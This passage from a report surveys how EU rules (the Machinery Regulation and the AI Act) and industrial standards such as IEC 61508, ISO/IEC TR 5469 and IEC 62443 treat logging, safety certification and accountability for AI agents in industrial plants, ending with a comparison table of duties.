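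The regulation is more specific than the AI Act about records. The machine must store data on the decisions of its safety software for one year after collection, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The stated purpose of both is to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation does not give a customer whose production line stopped because of the machine a right to see the data.

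These duties would cover a learned system that halts a robot when a worker comes too close, but not an auction that sends a cylinder head to the wrong machine, because the auction makes no safety decisions. It is also debatable whether a model that learned during development but no longer changes counts as self-evolving. This could determine whether many industrial products need an outside assessment.

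The 2026 amendments also change the Machinery Regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the duties in the original text may not be final. The European Commission can now limit duties under the AI Act where certain product laws already give equal protection. This could spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork without weakening safety, if the two sets of requirements really are equivalent.

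### Standards that predate the agents

Laws usually leave technical details to standards, and few established industrial standards were written with machine learning in mind. CISA finds that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. It points operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on securing AI, and advises them to check how well each applies to their plant.

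IEC 61508 is the central standard for functional safety. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they are allowed to fail. For a function that acts only when needed, the average probability of failure must be below 1 in 100 at level 2 and below 1 in 1,000 at level 3. Engineers would need about 300 independent tests without a failure to demonstrate the level 2 figure by testing alone with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They would need about 3,000 for level 3.

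A simulator can run that many tests in an afternoon, but the results count as evidence only if the tests resemble the emergencies the system will face. Engineers can examine a simple trip circuit part by part and calculate how often each part fails, but they have no comparable method for a neural network. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

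ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, takes a more open approach. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function around it. The second arrangement is easier to justify today because it resembles runtime assurance. The report contains no requirements that a manufacturer could certify against. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still working on a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

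IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial security, uses the zones and conduits described earlier. It also calls for logs of security-related events that include details such as the time, source, type and result. Such a log could show that an authorised agent changed a setpoint at 10:12. It need not show which forecast led the agent to do so, because the standard was written to address unauthorised access, not faulty reasoning by a legitimate program. A plant can therefore meet the standard and still be unable to trace a cascade among its agents.

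### Who has to do what

| Source | Who has to comply | From when | What they must record or explain | Does it cover agents of different companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | Nobody; advice for infrastructure operators | December 2025 | Recommends logs of inputs, outputs and times, and explanations where possible | Barely; it mentions cascading failure and contracts with vendors |
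| OWASP's list for agents | Nobody | 2026 edition | No legal duty | Yes, as a category of risk |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Nobody | August 2026 | Proposes signed records that companies can combine | Yes, in detail, for language-model agents |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers and deployers of AI safety components in the listed sectors | 2 December 2027 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; instructions for the deployer; no individual right to an explanation | Partly; each provider must consider other systems, but there is no joint record |
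| EU AI Act, AI in products | Mainly providers of high-risk AI embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Similar logs and instructions, unless product law replaces them | Partly, as above |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023 text) | Mainly manufacturers | 20 January 2027 | Safety decisions for one year and software versions for five, for the authorities | No |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 | Companies whose contracts or regulators require them | Already in use | Evidence that safety functions work; security events | Only the security of the connection, not the truth of the messages |
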